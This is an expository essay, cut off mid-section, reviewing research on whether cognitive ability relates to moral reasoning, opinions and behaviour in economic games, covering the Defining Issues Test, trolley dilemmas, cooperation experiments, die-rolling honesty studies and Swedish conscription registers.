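The first two stages are "preconventional", the middle two "conventional" and the last two "postconventional". Kohlberg believed that people move through the stages in this order and that moral growth depends on intellectual growth. For example, a child must be able to imagine how an act looks to somebody else before she can reason at stage 3. If he was right, more able children should advance faster.

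Kohlberg's method was an interview with open questions. In the 1970s his student James Rest developed a quicker multiple-choice test, the Defining Issues Test (DIT). According to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT*, respondents read six stories, or five in the revised version, and say whether the main character should act, or that they can't decide. They then rate and rank a list of considerations by importance. The traditional score, P, rises with the importance a person gives to postconventional considerations. Rest and Narvaez, who revised the test, also use a newer score, N2, which did better than P in earlier checks of the test's validity.

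Many people show postconventional reasoning on the DIT, but Kohlberg's interview detects little reasoning at stage 5 and almost none at stage 6. Narvaez and Bock (2002) explain the gap by noting that interviewees must put their reasoning into words, while people taking the DIT only have to recognise a good reason. Epstein and others at Miami University gave the DIT to 234 people in three age groups and found no clear evidence for the order of the stages.

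### Moral judgement or vocabulary

Recognising a good reason still requires understanding it, and postconventional reasons tend to be abstract. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability?*, gave the DIT to two groups of adolescents from the most able 0.5% of their age group. They scored higher than classmates of average ability, and even higher than college freshmen four or five years older. Sanders and colleagues attributed this lead to verbal ability and found no support for the idea that the DIT measures something distinct from it.

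Stephen Thoma and three colleagues, including Rest, replied in 1999 with *Does moral judgment reduce to political attitude or verbal ability?*. A defender of the DIT can accept that its scores overlap with verbal ability, provided they also predict something that verbal ability does not. Suppose that DIT scores correlate 0.5 with verbal ability, and verbal ability correlates 0.2 with how fairly managers treat their staff. Verbal ability alone would then produce a correlation of 0.1 (0.5 × 0.2) between DIT scores and fairness. If researchers observed 0.1, the DIT would add nothing to a vocabulary test, but if they observed 0.3, it would be measuring something more. Eight years later, in *Assessing the relationship among Defining Issues Test scores and crystallised and fluid intellectual indices*, Derryberry, Jones and colleagues (2007) still described the findings on intelligence and the DIT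 as conflicting, although Derryberry had co-written the 1999 reply.

The adolescents may be better at moral reasoning even if verbal ability fully explains their lead. Children with large vocabularies read more, including some moral arguments. If this reading improved their moral reasoning, comparing only people with equal verbal ability would hide a real benefit. Sanders and colleagues' result is therefore a good reason to measure verbal ability in such studies, but a weaker reason to think that the adolescents' reasoning was no better.

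Critics, including the psychologist Nicholas Emler and two colleagues in 1998, have also suggested that DIT scores largely reflect political identity. Thoma and colleagues (1999), in *What does the DIT measure?*, agreed that moral judgement and political reasoning overlap but denied that political identity could explain the scores. The scoring does favour some outlooks. Someone who reasons carefully from scripture will probably get a low score, because the DIT treats appeals to authority as conventional. Professional political scientists and philosophers got the highest scores, and the Center for the Study of Ethical Development uses agreement with their choices as a proxy for a humanitarian liberal outlook. A positive correlation between ability and DIT scores could mean that abler people reason better about morality, or that they reason more like these political scientists and philosophers.

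### Gifted children

Claims that bright children are morally advanced are older than Kohlberg's stages. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (Fasko and Fair, 2025) begins its review with a 1941 paper by Wiggam, who thought science had established that "as man evolves in intelligence the higher he becomes in moral character". Wiggam reported that brighter children were more honest, but gave no evidence that the tests of honesty were reliable.

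Fasko and Fair find that later studies share several faults. Many researchers treated "gifted" as meaning "intelligent", even though a school may call a child gifted because of her musical ability. Others used whichever children were easiest to reach. In a 1977 study, for example, all 100 pupils came from one Jewish school in an American city. In a 2022 Spanish study of 44 children, the researchers relied on an unspecified professional's judgement to identify the able children and gave no standard intelligence test.

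Selection by teachers probably matters most, because it favours a positive result. Beißert and Hasselhorn (2016), in *Individual Differences in Moral Development*, note that teachers often choose the children for gifted programmes, and that family background and diligence influence their choices. A teacher may also be more likely to nominate a considerate child than an equally clever bully. If so, the gifted group will look morally advanced partly because teachers picked children who behave well.

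The older results were also mixed. In a 1956 study that Fasko and Fair describe, highly intelligent pupils beat average pupils on two of four parts of a moral judgement test, but older average pupils beat younger, highly intelligent ones on the same two parts. Sanders and colleagues' adolescents, by contrast, outscored people several years older.

Beißert and Hasselhorn tried to avoid these faults. They tested 129 German children aged six to eight, about half of them from programmes for the gifted, and measured each child's intelligence with a test that used only figures. The children heard four stories about ordinary misdeeds, such as stealing another child's sweets or refusing to share with a child in need. All of them said that each act was wrong, so they did not differ in knowing the rules. They then imagined having done each act themselves and said how they would feel and why.

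The researchers used these answers to score moral motivation, the willingness to follow a moral rule even to one's own disadvantage. A child got two points for expecting to feel bad for a moral reason (the other child would be sad), one point for expecting to feel bad for another reason (the teacher might find out), and none for expecting to feel good. Intelligence correlated 0.04 with moral motivation and −0.03 with guilt.

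With about 125 children, a correlation of 0.04 is compatible with any true value between roughly −0.14 and 0.21, so the study rules out a strong relation but not a weak one. Nearly all the children were also of average ability or above. Beißert and Hasselhorn suggest that a child may need some minimum level of ability to understand such situations, and that ability above that level may make no difference.

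A second researcher coded about a quarter of the interviews and agreed closely with the first, so Fasko and Fair are partly mistaken when they complain that the study reports no reliability for the interviews. They mention the second coding themselves further on. Their objection that finding patterns in figures is only one part of intelligence is stronger. The DIT results suggest that verbal ability is the part most likely to matter for moral reasoning, and Beißert and Hasselhorn deliberately left it out. Their result suggests that quick reasoning about shapes does little to make a seven-year-old feel bad about stealing, which does not contradict the finding that verbally gifted adolescents recognise more sophisticated moral arguments.

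Fasko and Fair also cite a study of people whose prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, was damaged before they were 16 months old. Despite growing up with normal language and intelligence, these patients did not acquire moral rules, and some stole from shops and failed to respond to punishment.

### Killing one person to save five

Kohlberg ranked people's reasons, but other researchers are more interested in the conclusions people reach. A sacrificial dilemma asks whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save several others. In the classic example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a man in front of it. It is consequentialist to accept the killing because fewer people die, and deontological to reject it because of a duty not to kill or because the man has a right to his life.

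According to the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process account, a different mental process drives each answer. The thought of pushing the man produces a quick emotional reaction against it, while slower deliberation compares the deaths that would result from each choice. When the two conflict, a person has to override the emotion to give the consequentialist answer. If deliberation depends on cognitive ability, people with higher ability should accept the sacrifice more often.

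The evidence for the emotional half of this account is stronger and much more consistent than the evidence for the deliberative half. Bostyn and colleagues cite correlations of 0.17 to 0.30 between concern for others and deontological answers, although this appears to be because empathetic people dislike carrying out the act, rather than because they feel more for the victim. On deliberation, Greene's team found that 82 people became slower to give consequentialist answers, but not deontological ones, when they had to do a second mental task at the same time. Two later studies, one with 311 people, failed to repeat this result, and two others found that a second task made people accept the sacrifice less often.

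Bostyn and colleagues saw that earlier researchers had not separated the ability to deliberate from the motivation to deliberate. Doing a second task at the same time uses up mental capacity, but it can also make a person stop trying. To test ability alone, Bostyn and colleagues compared intelligence scores with answers to dilemmas in three studies, with 675 people in total. In two of them, people rated how appropriate each option was in ten dilemmas.

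The other study used a method that separates people who weigh consequences from those who don't mind harming others, since both may be willing to push the man. Participants judged ten dilemmas in which the harm would prevent something worse, such as torturing someone to stop a bomb, and ten in which it would not, such as torturing someone to protect a bus stop. A person's consequentialist score is the share of pointless harms she rejects minus the share of useful harms she rejects. Suppose Clara rejects 90% of pointless harms and 40% of useful ones, while Dan rejects 40% of each. Clara's score is 0.5 and Dan's is 0, even though they gave the same answers to the standard dilemmas, in which the harm is useful. The deontological score is the share of useful harms a person rejects divided by one minus her consequentialist score, which is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for Clara and 0.4/1 = 0.4 for Dan.

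Across the three studies, intelligence correlated −0.02 with consequentialist judgement and 0.04 with deontological judgement. Neither differed reliably from zero.

### What a Bayes factor of 7.2 means

Bostyn and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor to check whether their studies had been too small to find a relation between intelligence and consequentialist judgement. It was 7.2 in favour of no relation, meaning that the results were 7.2 times as probable if the two are unrelated as if they are positively related.

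"No relation" is 7.2 times as likely to be true as a positive relation only if the two were equally plausible beforehand. A reader who thought they were should now be about 88% confident that there is no relation (7.2 out of 8.2). A reader who had thought a positive relation three times as likely as none should be only about 71% confident.

The figure also depends on how strong a positive relation is assumed to be. The main analysis assumed that if there was a relation, the correlation was as likely to be above 0.2 as below it. Across 36 different sets of assumptions, the Bayes factor ranged from 2.73, which is weak evidence, to 199.5, which is overwhelming. It was highest when the researchers assumed that any relation would be strong, because the data contradict a strong relation most clearly. No study of 675 people could distinguish a true correlation of 0.05 from zero. The results are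 therefore good evidence against the sizeable relation that the dual-process account would lead us to expect, but provide little evidence for or against a tiny one.

Bostyn and colleagues argue that the difficulty lies in weighing conflicting moral rules, so one could expect ability to matter even though anyone can see that five is more than one. They add that people who accept the sacrifice risk looking cold and untrustworthy. They concede that ability may still matter for other kinds of consequentialist thinking, such as whether to help strangers as much as one's own family.

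### Why reflection might matter when ability does not

Scores on cognitive reflection puzzles correlate only weakly with consequentialist judgement, at about 0.09 on average across four samples, weighted by the number of people. Reflection first looked like a better predictor than ability because Joseph Paxton's team found a correlation of 0.39 in 2012, but in only 41 people. Later samples of 269, 246 and 316 people gave 0.15, 0.00 and 0.08. Paxton's team also found that people were more likely to give consequentialist answers if they solved reflection puzzles beforehand, but a study more than three times as large did not replicate this.

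Bostyn and colleagues conclude that any link between deliberation and consequentialist answers comes from people's motivation to think rather than their ability. They suggest that people who like to think things over take longer to answer, which gives the emotional reaction time to fade. On this account, a clever person who answers at once would do so before the reaction had faded.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Bostyn and colleagues did not measure motivation, so they are comparing their own participants with other researchers'. Even if the studies were otherwise alike, the gap between correlations of 0.09 and −0.02 is only just larger than chance would easily produce in samples of this size. Measuring intelligence, motivation and response time in the same people would be more convincing. For now, neither ability nor reflection is much help in predicting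 how someone will answer a sacrificial dilemma.

Even if abler people had accepted the sacrifice more often, this would not have shown that their values were better. Philosophers disagree about whether killing one person to save five is right, and counting which answer clever people prefer cannot settle the question. Greene has argued that social progress relies on a consequentialist perspective, and from that point of view Bostyn and colleagues find it encouraging that lower ability does not prevent people from adopting this perspective. Someone who believes that killing an innocent person is always wrong could be equally encouraged that high ability does not lead people to abandon that belief.

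### Abler people and changes of opinion

Opinions on real moral issues, such as divorce or homosexuality, are more clearly related to ability than answers to dilemmas are. The Institute for Futures Studies in Sweden describes a large body of research showing that people with higher cognitive ability hold more liberal opinions, and outlines a project to explain why. Its researchers think that public opinion gradually becomes more liberal because the arguments for liberal positions persuade people, and that people with higher ability change their minds sooner because they find moral arguments easier to understand.

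On this account, the difference in opinion between abler and less able people should depend on how far opinion has changed. Suppose everyone starts opposed to divorce, and each year the arguments persuade 10% of the remaining opponents among abler people and 5% among everyone else. After ten years, 65% of the abler group and 40% of the other group will accept divorce, a gap of 25 percentage points. After forty years the figures will be 99% and 87%, and the gap will have halved. Ability should therefore be only weakly related to opinions on questions that society has settled or has barely begun to discuss. A theory that abler people are permanently more tolerant by nature would not predict this rise and fall. The institute plans four studies in the United States, Britain and Sweden to test its account.

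*Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study published that year by the psychologist Joshua Isen and his team, who used data on families in Minnesota. They measured traditionalism with questions about obscenity, religious authority and strict discipline for children. Among 3,291 middle-aged parents, higher ability strongly predicted less traditional views in those who had been to college, but only weakly in those whose education had ended with high school. This suggests that the ability to understand arguments may not be enough to make people less traditional if they have nowhere to hear those arguments.

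The parents' answers could not show which came first, so Isen's team also followed 2,769 of the children, at ages 17, 24 and 29. At 17, ability was unrelated to traditionalism, and teenagers who later went to a four-year university were slightly more traditional. Those who went to college became less traditional during their twenties, and the most able changed the most. Those who never went became slightly more traditional, and their ability made no measurable difference.

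If ability made people less traditional on its own, some effect should have appeared by age 17, and able people who did not go to college should have changed too. The results weaken the simplest version of the argument account, but fit a version in which young people meet the arguments at college. They also help to explain why more able adults valued tradition less in the earlier questionnaires, since much of that relation may come from adults who went to college.

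Isen's team suspects that professors matter more than fellow students, because abler people changed the most even though they are better at resisting peer pressure. This inference is shaky, since a student who resists pressure from her friends may still find their arguments convincing. The team also suggests that bright students may be quicker to notice that calling for social change brings prestige at universities, and may adopt such opinions superficially. Researchers could test the two explanations at religious colleges whose staff defend traditional views. Able students should become more traditional there if they adopt whatever opinions bring prestige.

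College may not be the cause, because the study did not assign these young people to college at random. The most able may have chosen universities where liberal views were already common. People who skip college often marry and have children earlier, which may make them more traditional. Most participants were white and from the Upper Midwest, where colleges may differ from those elsewhere.

### Is a more liberal opinion a better one?

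A shift towards liberal opinions is a moral improvement only if those opinions are right, and a correlation with ability cannot establish that. People who change their minds sooner can lead others to adopt mistaken views. In the early twentieth century many scientists and educated reformers supported eugenics, which they considered modern and humane, and several countries sterilised people against their will. People can accept an argument because it is sound, but also because it is fashionable or comes from someone with prestige.

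A change of opinion is easier to call an improvement when the old opinion depended on a factual mistake. A father may support beating children because he believes that it makes them better behaved. If he learns that it does not and changes his mind, even people who share his respect for authority can agree that his new opinion rests on better evidence. Cognitive ability could well help people correct such mistakes. Researchers would have to test this by asking people what they believe about the effects of beating children, as well as whether they approve of it.

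## Experiments with real money: giving, cooperating and cheating

In the games that economists use to study altruism and honesty, a kind or honest player often goes home with less money. The sums are small and most of the players are students, but researchers can observe people actually choosing between their own interest and someone else's. Whether cognitive ability makes any difference depends a great deal on whether the players meet once or many times.

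### Dividing money with a stranger

The recipient in a dictator game is an anonymous stranger who cannot repay or punish the dictator. Economists therefore usually treat a gift as a sign of concern for the recipient, although some dictators may only want to look decent to the experimenter. The students in Chen and colleagues' experiment kept an average of $6.11 out of $10. In a second version, the recipient got three dollars for every dollar a student gave up, but those students kept more, an average of $7.18.

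Social value orientation is the weight a person gives to someone else's payoff compared with her own. The first of Chen and colleagues' nine small divisions offers these options:

| You | The other person | Who would choose it |
|---|---|---|
| 480 points | 80 points | A competitive person, who wants the widest lead |
| 540 points | 280 points | An individualist, who wants the most for herself |
| 480 points | 480 points | A prosocial person, who wants the largest total |

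By the usual rule, a person belongs to a type if she gives that type's answer to at least six of the nine divisions. About 40% of the students were prosocial, about 40% were individualists, 5% were competitive, and the rest fitted no type. A hundred points were worth about two cents, so the prosocial answer above cost a student little more than one cent and gave the other person four cents more.

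Students with higher maths scores were more generous in both tasks, unlike those with better grades, but the evidence for this contrast is weak. Maths scores correlated −0.19 with dollars kept, and grades correlated 0.13, but neither correlation is statistically significant. The contrast is sharper among students with similar scores on the other measures. Among them, a full grade point went with keeping roughly $1.50 more, and ten percentile places in maths with keeping roughly 40 to 55 cents less. But the relation with grades was clear only among the 86 students whose exam scores were on record, and could not be distinguished from chance among all 185 with recorded grades. Verbal scores had no clear relation with giving in the dictator game.

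Other experiments do not settle the question, and reviewers disagree about what some of them found. Brandstätter and Güth concluded in 2002 that ability was unrelated to how people bargain, but Chen and colleagues point out that their figures include a correlation of −0.29 between test performance and giving. Higher-scoring participants also expected other people to give less (−0.34), so some of them may have thought that keeping most of the money was normal. Ben-Ner and colleagues (2004) found that more able women gave less, with no clear relation among men. Chen and colleagues count an experiment by Benjamin and colleagues as weak evidence that more able people are more selfish, while another review counts it as showing no effect. Millet and Dewitte (2007) found that people who did better on a matrix test were more willing to give a stranger more than they took for themselves, but the money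 in that study was hypothetical.

There are slightly more negative results when giving costs real money. They come from small samples, though, and in most of them participants had no reason to try hard on the ability test. Chen and colleagues suspect this affected the results, but the main evidence is their own maths result, which comes from 86 students.

### When giving costs little

What a gift costs the giver helps explain some of the disagreement. In *Social preferences and cognitive reflection*, Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara (2015) had 98 students in Rome make 24 decisions about dividing money. In some, the dictator could help the other player only by giving up money, as in the ordinary dictator game. In others, the dictator's own payment was fixed and she chose only how much the other player got. They then compared students who had solved at least two of three reflection puzzles with students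 who had given the tempting wrong answer to at least two.

When giving was costly, the reflective students gave the other player 7.9% of the amount available and the impulsive students gave 11.5%. When giving was free, the reflective students gave more, 74% compared with 64%. A person who dislikes being worse off than somebody else has a reason to withhold money even if she cannot keep it, and the impulsive students generally behaved as if they disliked unequal outcomes. In the costly decisions, the reflective students' choices were indistinguishable from self-interest.

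In *The cognitive basis of social behavior*, Corgnet, Espín and Hernán-González (2015) found a similar pattern among 150 American students. Each student chose four times between an even split and an uneven one.

| Even split (self, other) | Uneven split (self, other) | Students choosing the uneven split | More reflective students |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2, $2 | $2, $1 | 14% | Chose it less often |
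| $2, $2 | $3, $1 | 77% | No clear difference |
| $2, $2 | $2, $4 | 58% | Chose it more often |
| $2, $2 | $3, $5 | 69% | Chose it more often |

The more and less reflective students differed most on the third choice. Nearly 80% of the more reflective half let the other person have $4, compared with about 42% of the less reflective half. In the fourth, almost a third of all the students gave up a dollar to stop someone from getting three dollars more. The second choice was the only one in which students had to pay to help somebody, and reflection made no clear difference to it. In a follow-up with 158 students in Madrid, reflective students were less likely to be strongly altruistic, meaning willing to help at a high cost to themselves.

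Corgnet and colleagues call this attitude mild altruism. Reflective people seem to prefer a larger total and to care less who gets it, as long as their own share doesn't shrink much. *Deliberation favours social efficiency by making people disregard their relative shares* reaches the same conclusion from six similar decisions by people in the United States and India. This preference would also explain why Chen and colleagues' more able students did well on the nine small divisions, where giving up one cent gave the other person about four.

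These results concern reflection more than ability. The American students also took a matrix test, and high scorers tended to respond in the same way as good puzzle-solvers, but less strongly. Among students with equal puzzle scores, matrix scores no longer predicted anything. That may understate the role of ability, because the matrix test was too easy to separate able students from very able ones. Most students got at least 14 of the 18 matrices right.

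Studies with larger and more varied samples suggest that reflection can also lower giving. Cueva, Iturbe-Ormaetxe and colleagues (2015), in *Cognitive (Ir)reflection*, combined eight projects with almost 1,200 participants and found stronger social preferences among impulsive participants. Codeluppi, Pancotto and Righi (2017), in *Reflexivity reduces pro-sociality but only among strategic subjects*, tested adults from Italy's general population. Reflective participants gave less only if they were also good at a guessing game, in which a player wins by predicting what the other players will predict. Perhaps reflection makes people ask what a gift will achieve, and those who think strategically notice that an anonymous gift will bring them nothing in return.

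### Hurrying and distracting the giver

Comparing reflective people with impulsive ones cannot show what reflection does, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Experimenters can test its effect more directly by changing how much similar people think. They may give people seven seconds to decide, or make them hold a seven-digit number in memory while they divide the money. Others tire people out with a demanding task beforehand, or encourage them to trust their intuition. All these methods should increase giving if people are naturally generous and reason their way into selfishness, and reduce it if people are naturally selfish and need to think to restrain themselves.

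In 2020 Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens pooled 60 such experiments, with 12,574 participants in 12 countries. Preventing people from deliberating changed giving by −0.015 standard deviations (margin of error −0.070 to 0.041). In Chen and colleagues' basic dictator game, where gifts out of $10 had a standard deviation of $2.66, an effect of that size would lower the average gift by four cents. The margin of error would run from about 19 cents less to 11 cents more.

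The average could be zero because opposite effects cancel out. Thirteen of the 60 experiments did find a clear effect, eight towards selfishness and five towards generosity, while chance alone should produce about three. Fromell and her colleagues looked for conditions under which hurried people give more or less. The size of the stakes, the country, the kind of participant and whether the money went to a charity made no clear difference. Neither did the participant's sex, although an earlier pooled analysis had reported that intuition makes women more generous. The one possible exception was whether the game asked people to give their own money or take someone else's, but the evidence was mixed. Some of the 13 results may be due to chance and have been published because they were interesting.

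So deliberation in general probably does not make people either more selfish or kinder when giving costs them something. A person who stops to think may remember a reason to give, such as a stranger's need, or a reason not to, such as an unpaid bill. We therefore cannot expect abler people to be more selfish, or kinder, simply because they think more. Fromell and her colleagues left out experiments in which helping cost nothing, so their result does not apply to those decisions, where reflective people were most clearly kinder. The experiments also did not vary ability, since an able person given only seven seconds to decide still has views formed over a lifetime about what strangers deserve.

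### Cooperating once

Only one player makes a choice in the dictator game, but when people can help or exploit each other, the outcome usually depends on what both do. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) used the following payoffs.

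| Points for you | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 48 | 12 |
| You defect | 50 | 25 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 50 instead of 48 if the other cooperates, and 25 instead of 12 if the other defects. If both defect, they get 25 each, although they could have had 48 each by cooperating. In a single round with a stranger, a player who cares only about money should defect, so cooperation suggests either kindness or a failure to understand the game.

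*Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Kanazawa and Fontaine, 2013) reports that more intelligent players were more likely to defect when the game was played only once. Kanazawa and Fontaine suggest that people cooperate with anonymous strangers because human brains evolved when choices were rarely anonymous, and that intelligent people are less likely to make the mistake of feeling that others will know what they chose. If they are right, the abler players were not necessarily less kind, since some of the others may have cooperated only because of that mistake.

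An experiment in Heidelberg, which included a check for misunderstanding, points in the opposite direction. In *Smart or Selfish*, Lohse (2014) put students into anonymous groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. A student could keep a token, worth 20 cents, or put it into a common pot, which paid 10 cents to each of the four. Contributing a token therefore cost the student 10 cents and gave the other three a total of 30 cents. Students who solved none of three reflection puzzles contributed 44% of their tokens on average. Those who solved all three contributed 73% on average, and half of them contributed everything.

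Other students played the same game with a computer instead of three other people. They knew that no one would receive the money, so any contribution had to come from confusion or a similar mistake. Students who had solved no puzzles still paid in 36%, not clearly less than the 44% that others like them had given to real people, while the rest paid in about 25%. Much of the apparent cooperation among unreflective players may therefore be confusion, and counting contributions alone would understate the difference in real cooperation.

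When Lohse gave another group only seven seconds to decide, puzzle scores were no longer related to contributions. Reflective students seem to have needed time to work out that contributing tripled the value of what they gave up. This again fits mild altruism, since giving cost them little. But cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma also costs little, at least with a partner who cooperates, so the low cost of giving cannot explain why Kanazawa and Fontaine found the reverse. Lohse also cites a study of a similar game by Nielsen and colleagues, in which strict free-riders scored higher on the puzzles than people who cooperated. Respectable experiments on one-shot cooperation have therefore produced evidence for both sides.

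### When cooperation pays

If the same two players meet again, even a selfish player may have a reason to cooperate, because her partner can punish her later for defecting. Economists call this the folk theorem. Garett Jones, an economist who has studied intelligence and cooperation, says it got the name because it seemed so obvious that nobody wanted to take credit for it.

To see when cooperation earns more than defection, suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ. The payoffs are *R* for mutual cooperation (the reward), *T* for defecting against a cooperator (the temptation), *P* for mutual defection (the punishment) and *S* for cooperating against a defector (the sucker's payoff). Suppose also that your partner cooperates until you defect and then defects for the rest of the game.

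If you always cooperate, you can expect *R* in this round, δ*R* in the next, δ²*R* in the one after, and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − δ). If you defect now, you get *T* once and then *P* in every later round, which adds up to *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays at least as well when

*R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives *R* ≥ *T* − δ*T* + δ*P*, and rearranging gives

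δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

The top of the fraction is what you gain today by defecting, and the bottom is the payoff from cheating a cooperator minus the payoff from mutual defection. With Proto and colleagues' payoffs, the threshold is (50 − 48)/(50 − 25), or 0.08, so cooperation can pay even when the chance of another round is only 8%.

Proto and colleagues ran the game with continuation probabilities of 0.75 and 0.5, both far above the threshold. At 0.75, a pair plays four rounds on average. Steady cooperation then earns an average of 192 points, and defecting from the start earns 125. At 0.5, a pair plays two rounds on average, and the totals are 96 and 75.

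These sums are for a partner who is willing to cooperate, but a player can't tell at first whether a stranger is. If the stranger always defects, opening with cooperation earns 13 fewer points than defecting (12 instead of 25). At 0.75, the player risks those 13 points for a possible gain of 67 (192 − 125), so cooperation is worth trying if at least 16% of strangers cooperate conditionally. At 0.5, the possible gain is only 21 points, and the share has to be at least 38%. A sensible selfish player would therefore be warier in the shorter game, even though cooperation can earn more in both.

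### Groups of higher and lower ability

Proto and colleagues gave students at the University of Warwick a matrix test. The students returned two days later to play for money. In the main sessions, the researchers had sorted them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups without telling them. The students played one repeated game after another for 45 minutes, and each game was with a new partner from their own group.

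When each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another, the higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups started with similar rates of cooperation. By the end, the higher-scoring groups cooperated 80% to 90% of the time, while the lower-scoring groups stayed at about 40%. The higher-scoring students also earned more per round. They played more rounds in the same time, so practice might explain the gap, but a clear difference remained when the researchers compared the groups after equal numbers of rounds. By then, 21% of the higher-scoring students followed a strategy of always defecting, compared with 43% of the lower-scoring students.

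Proto and colleagues trace most of the gap to small lapses. After a round in which both players had cooperated, players with lower scores were more likely to defect, which gained them two points immediately but usually lost them many more later. The researchers compare this to a known failure of attention, in which people with lower test scores can recite a rule correctly but still forget to apply it. Small lapses add up quickly. For example, if each player slips in one round out of 50, a cooperating pair has an 89% chance of getting through the next three rounds without a slip. If each player slips in one round out of ten, the chance is 53%. After a slip, mutual suspicion may last for the rest of the game.

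Calling these defections errors is an interpretation, because a player who was greedy for two more points would have done the same. But the team's other games support the idea that the temptation of a quick gain leads players to defect. In one, the stag hunt, both players also got 48 points for choosing the joint option, but anyone who abandoned a cooperating partner immediately dropped to 25. Students of both ability levels soon learned to coordinate and continued to do so.

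After a partner defected, more able players punished at least as often as others did. This probably helped everyone, because in sessions that mixed students of all abilities, cooperation rose over time among the less able as well. Players of the same ability earned about three points less per round in lower-ability groups than in mixed ones. How well a person does may therefore depend less on her own ability than on the ability of the people around her.

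### Universities, twins and known scores

In 2008, Jones had already found a similar pattern by comparing repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments that other researchers had run at different universities. Students cooperated more at universities with higher average SAT scores. His estimates imply that cooperation rises from about 30% at a university with an average score of 1000 to about 51% at one with an average of 1450, or nearly five percentage points per 100 SAT points. Selective universities differ from others in many ways besides ability, such as how rich their students are and how likely those students are to know one another. The comparison also uses university averages, so it cannot show whether abler students within a university cooperated more.

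Segal and Hershberger avoided some of these problems by having twins play 100 rounds against each other. In pairs with a higher average IQ, both twins cooperated more often (a correlation of 0.31) and both defected less often (−0.27). Twins are unusual, since they know each other well and will keep seeing each other after the experiment.

Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that telling players about one another's intelligence reduced cooperation. Abler players trusted a partner less when they knew he had a lower score. In a game where the players had to coordinate but each preferred a different outcome, abler players used the information to push for the outcome they wanted, but gave way when the two outcomes were very unequal.

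In two early sessions, Proto and colleagues told players their own scores and the session average, and cooperation did not seem to change. However, those players learned nothing about any particular partner. Cooperation seems to suffer when a player knows that her partner is less able. An intelligent player may reasonably expect such a partner to break off cooperation, since less able players did so more often. But her distrust can lead him to do so, and both then earn less than they would have without that information.

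### Lying about a die

Cheating is in one way easier to interpret than cooperation, because no partner can retaliate against a secret lie. Ruffle and Tobol (2016), in *Clever enough to tell the truth*, asked 427 Israeli soldiers to roll a die in private and report the number. Each point reported let a soldier leave the base half an hour earlier on Thursday afternoon. A soldier who rolled a one could therefore claim a six and leave two and a half hours earlier without any risk of being caught.

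The researchers could not identify individual liars either, but they knew that honest reports average 3.5. Soldiers with higher entrance scores, which the army uses to select recruits, reported more honestly on average. Ruffle and Tobol repeated the experiment for cash with 156 civilians, whom IZA's *Are you clever enough to tell the truth* describes as passers-by in a shopping mall, and got the same result. The abler soldiers were therefore probably not just less interested in going home early. The civilians' answers about their own honesty did not predict their reports, which is another reason not to rely on self-description.

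We cannot tell from the average reported roll whether a group told a few large lies or many small ones. Suppose a fifth of one group claim a six whatever they roll, and the rest are honest. The average report will be 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 6, or 4.0. In another group, 60% of the people add one point to their roll unless it is a six. The average is again 4.0, but half of this group have lied, compared with a sixth of the first.

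Abler participants seemed to tell small lies. The Independent compares them to the Swiss students who took part in the first experiment of this kind, few of whom went as far as claiming a six. The researchers who invented the game suggested that people choose modest lies because these are more believable if anyone asks. If so, abler people may be better at lying plausibly rather than more reluctant to lie. Or they may lie less because they care more about thinking of themselves as honest, and a small lie is easier to excuse. Either way, they took less than they could have, so any victims lost less. Whether that counts as better character depends on why they held back, which their reported rolls can't show.

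### Kindness or foresight

The repeated games give the strongest evidence in this area that abler people treat others better, but a selfish player with enough foresight would behave the same way. Proto and colleagues tested whether abler players have a general inclination to cooperate by lowering the chance of another round to 0.5. Cooperation was then low in both ability groups, apart from one unusual session. Abler players cooperated when it was likely to be profitable and mostly stopped when it was riskier, which fits far-sighted self-interest.

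The test is not decisive, because even a kind player will hesitate to cooperate if she expects her partner to defect. If he cooperates, she gives up two points by cooperating and he gains 36, so she needs to value his points at only about a twentieth of her own. If he defects, she gives up 13 points and he gains 25, so she needs to value his points about half as much as her own. The low cooperation in the short game is therefore evidence against strong altruism, but it is compatible with the mild altruism that reflective people showed in the one-shot choices, provided the players thought their partners were likely to defect.

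Other results from the same project also suggest that the gap between the groups was not due to kindness. The researchers asked players whether they cooperated because it was the right thing to do or because it made them feel nice, and the answers did not differ clearly by ability. They also sorted some students by agreeableness instead of test scores. Agreeable students cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, before anyone could respond to earlier play, and the difference faded with experience. Sorting by ability showed no clear difference at the start and a large one by the end. If abler players had been kinder, they should also have cooperated more in the first round.

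Reciprocity is harder to explain by foresight. In an experiment by Burks and colleagues in 2009, one player decided how much to transfer to another, who then decided how much to send back, which ended the game. People with higher IQ scores transferred more as first movers, perhaps because they expected a good return. But as second movers they also sent back more to people who had trusted them, and less to people who had not. Sending money back could not earn them anything, so a purely selfish player would have kept it all. This looks like a preference for treating people as they deserve, which is a moral attitude, though not the same as altruism.

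A known final round would separate the motives better than a random ending does. A player who has cooperated only for future gains should defect in the last round, while one who cares about her partner should still cooperate. Researchers would need to compare more and less able players in that round, after checking that both groups knew it was the last. Gifts to charity offer another test, because recipients can rarely repay the donor.

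## Population records of giving, voting and crime

Sweden is a good place to study charitable giving because every resident has an identity number that links conscription scores to other official registers. Elinder and Erixson (2025) used these registers in *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* to study giving, voting and car ownership among 1.2 million people.

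### Conscripts in middle age

Nearly all of these people were men born between 1951 and 1979, who took four tests (logic, verbal, spatial and technical) at 18 or 19. A good score led to a more attractive posting, so they had a reason to try hard. They were, on average, in their late forties or early fifties at the time of the behaviour that Elinder and Erixson studied.

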